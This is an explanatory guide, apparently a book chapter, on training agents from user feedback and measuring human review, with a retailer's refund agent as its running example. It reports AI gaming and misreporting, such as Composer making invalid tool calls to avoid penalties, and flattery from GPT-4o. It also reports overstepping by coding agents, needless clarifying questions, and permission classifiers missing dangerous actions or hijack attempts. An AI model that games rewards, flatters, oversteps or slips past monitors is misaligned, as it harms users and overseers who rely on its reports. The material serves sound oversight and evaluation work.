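Ratings take little effort to give, but users rarely give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, the retailer would get about one heart a day from 1,000 daily emails.

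Edits are more informative. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one edit supplies a corrected output to imitate, a preference for the new version over the old one, and a cost, measured by how much the person changed. If the person fixed only some of the faults, an agent trained to imitate the new version copies the rest, while training on the preference assumes only that the new version is better. The size of an edit can also misrepresent how serious the error was. Correcting $45.00 to $56.25 changes four digits, while a clerk who dislikes the email's greeting might rewrite a dozen words. The retailer should measure corrections to amounts in dollars.

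An approval means little without a record of how the reviewer reached it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording the time taken, the edit and rejection rates, what the screen showed about consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb customer-support pilot in which 40 support workers gave feedback on more than 5,000 live cases. They chose between two AI-written replies, said whether they would use one and why, marked which documents were relevant, and added any that were missing. The model's helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713 and its correctness score from 0.851 to 0.882. Labels that people had produced separately from live work gave more than half of both gains, so collecting feedback on the job had a modest advantage. The time between model updates also fell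 from three months to weeks.

In the pilot, training only on clear preferences made replies more helpful, but the sources they cited matched the workers' own less well. A worker can prefer one of two replies without wanting to send either. Keeping only the replies that workers would actually use raised both scores above the starting point, which is the pilot's most useful result for the retailer.

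Timing mattered for only one signal, the workers' notes on missing knowledge. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes written during the case, compared with 63.9% of those written afterwards. A clerk should therefore report a missing pricing rule immediately, but can leave the other questions until the queue is short.

### From one correction to a change

The clerk's figure of $56.25 comes from splitting the set's price in proportion to what the items cost separately. The retailer can use this correction in at least four ways.

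It can change the rule, so that ordinary software splits every set this way. This is enough when someone can state the right answer as a general rule, as they can here. The person in charge of the policy should approve the new rule first, because one clerk's correction may reflect only that clerk's habit.

It can add an entry to the agent's memory, a store of notes that the agent consults in later cases. A note would be enough for a fact about one product, such as that this grinder sells for $75 on its own. A note is a poor place for a policy, since the agent may not retrieve it. Notes also need a source and an expiry date, or the agent will keep using $75 after the price changes.

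The retailer can save the order as a test case with $56.25 as the expected answer, and run it on every new version of the agent. The test is worth adding alongside any of the other changes, though it doesn't fix anything itself. The retailer should also test a set whose two items cost the same, where an equal split is correct.

Finally, it can use the correction as a training example. This makes sense when the right behaviour is hard to write down, such as judging from a photo whether a grinder is damaged, and when there are many examples. Reviewers of the flagged queue catch only about 500 errors a month, and half-sets may account for a few dozen of them.

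The easiest fix may be to show the agent information it was missing. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found that three models repeated a question the user had already answered in 45 to 67% of test runs. The problem disappeared in the two models they retested once the software showed the agent its own earlier question. They suggest first checking what the agent can see, then changing its instructions, and retraining it last, because the earlier fixes take fewer resources and are easier to reverse.

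### How comparisons become a score

Some feedback is a matter of preference. For example, two emails may both promise $56.25, but a clerk may find one clearer. Developers can use such choices to train a reward model, which scores each output, and then train the agent to produce outputs that score higher.

The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices. If outputs A and B have scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

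1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A score difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

During training, the reward model scores both emails in a pair, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the clerk would choose the email they chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen email scored 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. The training software adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over many pairs. If clerks prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the penalty is lowest when A scores 1 point more than B.

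Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A high score means that people would probably prefer the output to others, even if all the outputs promise the wrong amount. The formula also merges different tastes. If half the clerks always prefer short emails and half always prefer long ones, short and long emails get equal scores, even though every clerk has a preference.

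Developers can also use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It applies the same curve to the agent's own model, making the preferred output more likely and the other less likely. Misra and colleagues use it on edits, treating the edited version as the preferred output.

### Using interventions to locate a fault

Zavattari and colleagues studied needless questions in their main experiment. Each task gave a model a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. Each task had two versions with the same request wording. The model should act in the version where only one item fitted, and ask in the version where the request was ambiguous.

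According to the paper's introduction, the models asked needless questions on 82 to 93% of unambiguous requests, but the detailed results give 84 to 90% for four models and 36% for the fifth, Phi-4. Neither range describes models in general, because the study included only models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. Of the 13 models considered, five qualified, and all five were fairly small.

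The intervention labels came from a rule-based overseer, not a human supervisor. The overseer had access to the right item, marked each unnecessary question and supplied the correct action. Two people, one of them the paper's first author, checked samples of its decisions and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.90. In one check, the other person's kappa was 0.79 before they corrected three typing errors.

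The researchers used the labelled cases to train two simple classifiers on each model's internal activity, one to predict whether the model was about to ask a question and the other to predict whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, the activity indicated that the request was clear even when the model went on to ask about it, so teaching those models to recognise ambiguity would be the wrong fix. When the researchers altered the activity linked to asking, the models acted in 72 to 100% of the new cases where they would have asked needlessly, depending on the model. Random alterations almost never had this effect.

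They then made the change only when the classifiers indicated that the request was clear but the model was about to ask a question. On one model, Qwen2.5-3B, this cut total failures by 74 to 83% across three runs. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made results worse in every run.

The method also made the model act on a few more ambiguous requests, roughly one for every 24 failures it removed. If a needless question costs the retailer $5, removing 24 saves $120. An agent that guesses between two orders would lose $75 on average, so the net saving would be about $45, much less than the fall in failures suggests.

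Retraining on the corrections was less predictable. It worked well on most of the models, but on Qwen it also removed 11 to 14 of about 100 legitimate questions and made the model repeat questions the user had already answered. Restricting the training to part of the network avoided this on Qwen but often caused failures elsewhere, and the researchers found no way to predict which approach would work. A retailer that trains its agent to ask less should check that it still asks when a customer has bought two grinders.

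This was a small, artificial test. A retailer that rents a model usually can't alter the model's internal activity, but it can still use intervention records to find the step where the agent went wrong.

### Learning from acceptances

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on acceptances at a much larger scale. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

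*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward used to train Cursor's suggestion model, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly releases an updated model and collects new data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours each time.

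The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer avoided the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

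A refund agent could learn something similar if the retailer scored it only on the refunds it completed, because escalating every half-set would raise its score. Acceptance is also weaker evidence of a correct refund than of correct code, because a customer who gets $45 instead of $56.25 may never notice.

### How feedback misleads

If the retailer counts every uncorrected refund as a good example, it mislabels 23.2 errors a day, made up of the 12 in unflagged cases and the 11.2 that reviewers miss. Approvals in the flagged queue are worse examples, because about 6% of them are errors. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors in that queue, the share would rise to 12%.

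Developers can also misread a lack of feedback as dislike. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, although almost no messages received a heart. Hearts were common in emotional conversations and when people said goodbye, so the label partly reflected the type of conversation.

Labelling only escalated cases distorts the data in another way. Errors are much more common among flagged refunds than overall, and the agent never learns from the errors that its risk score misses. The random sample of 40 unflagged cases helps with both problems. Each sampled case represents 20 unflagged cases, so the retailer should give it 20 times the weight of a flagged case when estimating the overall error rate.

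People also reward agreeable output. When Han and colleagues trained a model heavily on heart reactions, it received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Such heavy training could also make a model repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users in chat logs sometimes praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

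The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

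OpenAI's checks failed to catch the update's flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' response. Testing whether users like an agent won't reveal that it pleases them too much.

Corrections can have the same weakness. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may yield when a person challenges it, even if the person is wrong. If a clerk wrongly objects to $56.25 and the agent switches to $45, the retailer may record the change as a successful correction.

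### Do tired approvals train agents to be easier to approve?

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could make such problems worse over time. A tired reviewer approves work quickly because the explanation reads smoothly. The developer treats the approval as a success and trains the agent on it. The agent then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easier to skim, so the next reviewer checks them even less closely.

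Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", but there is evidence for parts of it. People caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The GPT-4o and Composer cases show that training on user responses can reward the wrong behaviour.

The most direct evidence for the remaining step is disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human judgement. People then accepted the models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the set-up. In the reading task, the model that scored the answers never saw the story, and the model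 that wrote them usually saw too little of it to answer. When the critics fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

The critics retested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't ruled out the effect. They also accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. To test the full loop, someone would have to train one agent on tired reviewers' approvals and another on carefully checked ones, then compare how many errors fresh reviewers catch in each agent's work.

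### Safeguards

The retailer can stop treating approvals as proof before it has the results of that experiment. It can train only on refunds that a second clerk has checked without seeing the first decision. It should also exclude seeded errors, which are known mistakes it plants to test reviewers, because any that a clerk misses will otherwise become examples of good work.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people review. They also propose tracking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. This idea is new and has no evidence behind it yet, but the retailer could try it with records it already keeps.

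Automatic filters help with careless labels. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove about a third of the training examples for the model that wrote replies. The replies then cited sources that better matched the workers' choices, but their helpfulness and correctness barely changed. The team also found that training on a mix of old and new feedback produced better document searches than training on new feedback alone.

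Before each release, the retailer should run its saved test cases, including some where the agent ought to ask, refuse or disagree with a clerk. It should count escalated and failed cases too, so that the agent can't improve its score by avoiding hard refunds. Someone should have the authority to stop a release when the agent's behaviour seems wrong, even if its approval rate has risen. OpenAI made a similar commitment after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

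A gradual release limits the damage from errors the tests miss. Suppose an update doubles the error rate to 8%. If it handles all 1,000 daily cases, it adds 40 errors a day, which cost $6,000 before any are caught in review. If it handles only 50, it adds two errors, which cost $300. Reviewing all 50 would cost another $100 a day, and if reviewers catch 60% of errors, the retailer would probably need about a week to distinguish the higher error rate from bad luck.

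## Measuring human review and deciding when to reduce it

A retailer whose clerks review every refund its AI agent handles has to decide when it can safely stop. That depends on how often the agent is wrong and what share of its errors the clerks catch. So far, the retailer has only assumed that they catch 60%.

### Five measures

The table shows a day's figures for the 200 flagged refunds, 28 of which are wrong. It assumes that clerks also stop 2% of the correct ones.

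| Measure | How to calculate it | Flagged refunds, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors stopped ÷ errors shown | 16.8 of 28, or 60% |
| False alarm rate | Correct refunds stopped ÷ correct refunds shown | 3.4 of 172, or 2% |
| Decisions changed | Refunds stopped or edited ÷ refunds shown | 20.2 of 200, or 10% |
| Time per item | From opening the request to deciding | 3 minutes |
| Harm that got through | Errors missed × cost of each | 11.2 × $150, or $1,680 |

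The retailer can get the number of decisions changed and the time per item from its approval log. For the other three, someone has to find out which refunds were wrong, and the clerks' decisions aren't enough to determine that. The table also leaves out the 12 errors among the unflagged refunds, which cost another $1,800 a day.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Suppose the clerks never stop a correct refund. If the agent makes 28 errors a day and the clerks catch 60% of them, they approve 91.6% of the flagged refunds. A month later the approval rate is 95.8%. The agent may have improved and now make 14 errors a day, or the clerks may have become careless and now catch 30% of errors. In both cases, the clerks stop 8.4 refunds a day, but missed errors cost $840 a day if the agent improved and $2,940 if the clerks got worse.

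Comparing clerks by approval rate is no better. Like the agreement rate in Utah, it doesn't show whether they stopped the right cases.

Trends in several measures together are more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These are warning signs at best, since reviewers may also get faster as they learn the job.

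### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. The retailer takes a closed refund whose correct amount it knows, changes one detail, such as the price or the card, and puts it in the queue as a new case. The clerk must be able to open the order as usual, and the software must block the payment even if the clerk approves it.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, has a design worth copying. It gave the reviewer four versions of each paper: a clean copy to measure false alarms and three copies with four errors each. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and spreading them over three copies kept each copy closer to a typical paper. A retailer should also keep seeded errors rare, because clerks who encounter an error in every third refund will be more alert than usual. One seeded refund a day for each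 of four clerks would add 2% to the queue, cost $8 a day and produce 100 results in 25 working days.

If the clerks catch 60 of the 100, their true catch rate could still be somewhat higher or lower. For a measured rate *c* and *n* seeded errors, the usual 95% interval is approximately

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

That gives 60% plus or minus 9.6 points. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%, runs from 50% to 69%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

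| Errors seeded | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39 to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50 to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55 to 65% |

For the retailer, 100 seeded errors are enough to decide whether to keep reviewing the flagged refunds. Review gains $1,700 a day at a catch rate of 50% and about $2,500 at 69%, so it should continue either way. But 100 are too few to rank the clerks, because each would have seen only 25, and a clerk who caught 15 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 41 to 77%.

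The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured rate will be too high however many the retailer plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* acknowledges that its seeded errors may not match those that occur naturally. Seeding copies of errors that customers or auditors found later should help, but it leaves out the kinds of error that everyone misses.

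A test can also give away the answer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents go beyond what a user asked for. In the paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when only that statement was removed. The study tested agents, but a note about the pricing rule in a seeded half-set would probably help a clerk in the same way.

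Recording what the clerk opened also helps explain missed errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. When it could look up one line of the companies' accounts, it caught a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught them all. It never missed an error on a line it had checked. People do miss errors in documents they have opened, so a clerk who opens the order and still approves $45 for the grinder probably needs a pricing rule, while one who never opens it may need more time or a better screen.

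### Blind second reviews and random audits

Seeded errors measure performance on errors that the retailer thought of. To learn about the others, it needs to look again at real cases.

In a blind second review, another clerk decides the same cases without seeing the first clerk's decisions. Suppose two clerks each review the day's 200 flagged refunds, and a third person confirms which of the refunds they stopped were errors. Each clerk found 17 errors, and 10 of these were the same, so the second clerk caught 59% of the errors the first clerk found. If the two clerks' mistakes are independent, the second clerk also caught about 59% of all the errors in the queue, which puts the total at about 17 ÷ 0.59, or 29. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

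The independence assumption is the weak point. If both clerks split every set equally, neither will find those errors, so the estimated catch rate will be too high and the estimated number of errors too low.

A random audit can find errors that both clerks would miss, if the auditor has more time and information. Suppose an experienced auditor spends ten minutes checking each of 300 randomly chosen refunds that clerks approved from the flagged queue, and finds that 18 (6%) were wrong. At the clerks' rate of $40 an hour, each check costs $6.67 and the whole audit costs $2,000. The clerks approve about 183 flagged refunds a day, so they miss about 11 errors a day. They stop 17, which means they catch about 61% of the errors in the flagged queue.

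The refunds to audit have to be chosen at random. An auditor who picks suspicious ones will find more errors per hour, but can't use that sample to estimate how common errors are. Customer complaints have a similar bias, because someone who is refunded $45 too much is unlikely to report it.

### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and tracking review times, but they also call this workplace surveillance. A company could collect the data to protect reviewers from fatigue and later use it to decide whom to dismiss. They leave open how best to apply these methods given that risk.

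The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A clerk paid for a high catch rate can reject every doubtful refund. A clerk who has to meet a minimum reading time can leave the request open without reading it. Clerks may also learn to recognise seeded cases and warn each other, which would raise the catch rate even though they miss as many real errors as before.

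The retailer can limit these problems by reporting the catch rate and false alarm rate together, for the whole team. It should tell clerks that it plants errors, what it records and how long it keeps the data, and promise not to use the results for pay or discipline. With only 25 results per clerk, any ranking would be based largely on luck. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Clerks should also see what they missed straight away, since participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more errors after seeing how their earlier work had performed.

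### How auto mode replaces routine approval

If measurement shows that human reviewers add little to some approvals, a permission classifier might replace the reviewers in those cases. The best-documented example is auto mode, now the usual starting mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how auto mode determines whether an action can run.

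Auto mode applies fixed rules first. Tools that only read or search can run without a check, and so can edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Users can add their own permissions, but auto mode sets aside any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were very broad.

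Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the fast filter and skip this slower stage.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to allow an action it should block, and removed the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

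When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, so a single false alarm doesn't end the task. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the process ends. This limit stops the agent from trying variations until one gets through.

People also make some decisions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode doesn't approve tools the user has marked "ask", or commands recognised as deleting critical folders.

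### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested auto mode on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases where an agent had overreached, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Missed among 52 real overreaching actions | Missed among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

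The reasoning stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped. An operator who cares more about safety than about avoiding interruptions could reasonably prefer the fast filter alone, or send the actions it blocks to a person for review.

The 17% figure is the most relevant and the least certain. It represents about nine misses, so its 95% interval is roughly 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

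Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably" a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Anthropic's later evidence

By August, Anthropic had more favourable results, including the experiment in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. It also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

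The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the users had their own work at stake. But Anthropic sells the product and ran the analysis, and a model did the grading. Anthropic also doesn't report how many sessions it examined, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced than other users or working on different tasks.

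The result could even reverse if the comparison covered all sessions instead of only flagged ones. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 100 manually approved sessions and 3 in 100 auto-mode sessions. Counting only harm in flagged sessions, serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. There is no particular reason to expect this 3-to-1 ratio, but without the real one, the figures can't show which mode is safer overall.

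Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, and the new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

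Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to use hostile text to hijack recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the checks off, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist hijacking than that the classifier prevents it.

### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found larger gaps. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk weren't. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval 74 to 87%).

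One reason was the rule about project files, which kept more than a third of the 253 actions from reaching the classifier because they were edits inside the project. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, since they designed their tasks to be hard. It does show that a miss rate depends on the mix of work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so current results might be better.

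*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with no approval. On 682 coding tasks where careless work would cause harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Auto mode also ran inside Claude Code, while the agent without approval ran in the researchers' own software, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

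A cleaner comparison kept Claude Code, the agent and the classifier's model the same, and changed only how approval worked. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives the approving model a short report of what changed, and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

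A command such as "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. In the paper's own software, the approving model blocked 62% of harmless commands when it had only the conversation, and 1% when it also had a report of the commands' effects. A more cautious model would not have solved the problem, because the necessary information wasn't in the text.

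A retailer can test a refund by applying it to a copy of the order and showing the result, since it can't make a real payment and then undo it. The test would reveal, for example, whether the customer's total refunds would exceed what they paid.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar classifier at OpenAI. The company's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only 3 cases.

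The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. OpenAI also found that it approved 99.1% of real requests that users had themselves approved. If tired users had approved some dangerous actions, the agent would have scored better by approving them too. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the agent, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

A permission classifier seems clearly better than no check and probably better than a person clicking through dozens of prompts. There is no good evidence yet that it beats a person who reviews a few important actions carefully.

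A permission classifier also checks whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for, not whether a refund is the right amount. It might stop a refund to the wrong card, but refunding $45 for half a grinder set is a permitted action with the wrong amount. The retailer could use a classifier to replace routine approvals and still need clerks who know how to price a set.

### The rule of three

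Before reducing review, the retailer needs to know how high the true error rate could be. If *n* cases contain no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

The rule estimates the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If each case has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

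The first phase of Utah's prescription pilot covered 250 patients. If an agent makes no errors in that many cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day would make 12 errors a day, costing $1,800.

This assumes that the reviewers would have noticed every error. If they catch only 60%, the true error rate could be as high as 2.0% (1.2% ÷ 0.6) even though they found no errors in 250 cases. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, it could be as high as 8.8%. The retailer should measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on the fact that they found no errors.

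The cases also have to be independent and similar to future ones. A run of 250 simple returns is almost no evidence about half-sets. The 720 failed attacks on Claude came from 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs ran ten times each. If all 720 were independent, they would be evidence that fewer than 0.4% of such attacks would succeed, but if the repeats always turned out the same way, the limit would be 4.2%.

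When errors are rare but expensive, the retailer needs a far longer record to justify ending review. Suppose a wrong bulk refund costs $10,000. By the earlier cost rule, a $2 review that catches 60% of errors pays for itself whenever the chance of error is above 0.033%. To show that the rate is lower than that, the retailer would need about 9,000 bulk refunds without an error. It may not handle that many in a decade, so it should keep reviewing bulk refunds.

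### Reducing review in stages

The unflagged refunds are a more realistic place to start. About 1.5% of them are wrong, so the retailer has only a 2% chance of seeing 250 without an error. It should estimate the error rate instead of waiting for a clean record, and compare that estimate with 2.2%, the rate above which a review saves more than it costs.

Suppose an auditor carefully checks 1,000 unflagged refunds and finds 15 errors. The 95% interval for the error rate is 0.9% to 2.5%. The upper end is slightly above the threshold, but if the true rate were 2.5%, skipping these reviews would lose the retailer only $200 a day. At the expected 1.5%, skipping them saves $520 a day. The audit costs $6,667 and would pay for itself in about 13 days, so a larger audit hardly seems necessary.

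The retailer could then reduce review in three stages:

| Stage | What people review | When to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every refund, before payment | At launch, and after a major change |
| Exceptions | The 200 flagged refunds and anything caught by a fixed rule, before payment; 40 random unflagged refunds, afterwards | The audit puts unflagged errors near or below 2.2%; clerks' measured catch rate on seeded errors is clearly above 9.5%; staff have tested that they can stop the agent |
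| Sampling | A random sample, after payment | Errors are below 2.2% even among flagged refunds; the retailer can correct mistakes cheaply |

Reviewing the flagged refunds breaks even at a 9.5% catch rate. That threshold is very low, so a retailer that barely exceeds it should fix its review process before relying on the reviews.

The refund agent is far from ready for the sampling stage. It made 28 errors in 200 flagged refunds, and at that rate, ending those reviews would cost the retailer $2,120 a day. To be ready, it would have to make no more than about 4 errors in the same 200.

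The retailer can move each type of action through the stages separately. Emails confirming a settled refund might reach the sampling stage within weeks, since a second email can correct most mistakes, while half-sets might stay in the exceptions stage indefinitely. Some users of auto mode divide their work similarly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who still checks each tool call by hand when working on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but their limits seem sensible.

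### When to go back

Before the retailer reduces review, it should set the conditions for restoring it. Setting them later would be harder, because the retailer will have reassigned the staff and become used to the savings.

Some events should immediately restore full review for that type of refund, without waiting for a statistically convincing number of cases. One payment to a stranger's card is enough, as is an agent finding a way to pay without going through the approval gate.

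For ordinary errors, a numerical trigger helps the retailer avoid reacting to chance. If an auditor checks 40 unflagged refunds a day, five days' samples contain 200 refunds and about 3 errors. The retailer might restore review if the auditor finds 7 or more errors in five days. If the error rate stayed the same, this would happen by chance about once in 30 five-day periods. If the rate rose fourfold, to 6%, the auditor would almost certainly reach that number within one period. If it only doubled, the chance would be about 40% per period, so detection would take two or three periods on average.

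Auditing 40 refunds a day for ten minutes each would cost $267 a day, about half of what the retailer saves by not reviewing unflagged refunds. The retailer could audit fewer refunds after a few quiet months, but it would then take longer to notice a problem.

Other signs worth investigating, even if they don't restore review automatically, include a fall in the catch rate on seeded errors, a sudden change in the number of flagged refunds, and a growing queue. OpenAI monitors its reviewing agent's approval and rejection rates, the delay it adds, and how often users override it. The retailer's closest equivalent to the override rate would be how often staff reverse a refund that the agent paid without review.

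### Starting again after a model change

An agent should go back to full review after a change of model or a major change to its tools, instructions or surrounding software, because its earlier record belongs to what was effectively a different agent. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one coding product and 27.7% in another. Changing the model within a single product shifted the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. Products that stopped to ask before continuing had the lowest rates, so even a change in how often the agent pauses could matter.

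A restart needn't take as long as the first launch. The retailer now knows the correct amounts for the 1,000 audited refunds, so it can test the new version on them without paying reviewers. If the new version makes many more errors than the old one, the retailer can reject it within a day. If it does well, it still needs a period of full review on live refunds, since it may fail in new ways or have been trained on some of the old cases.

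If gathering enough evidence takes a month and the model changes every three weeks, the agent will never leave full review. The retailer should therefore use a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, and choose when to upgrade.

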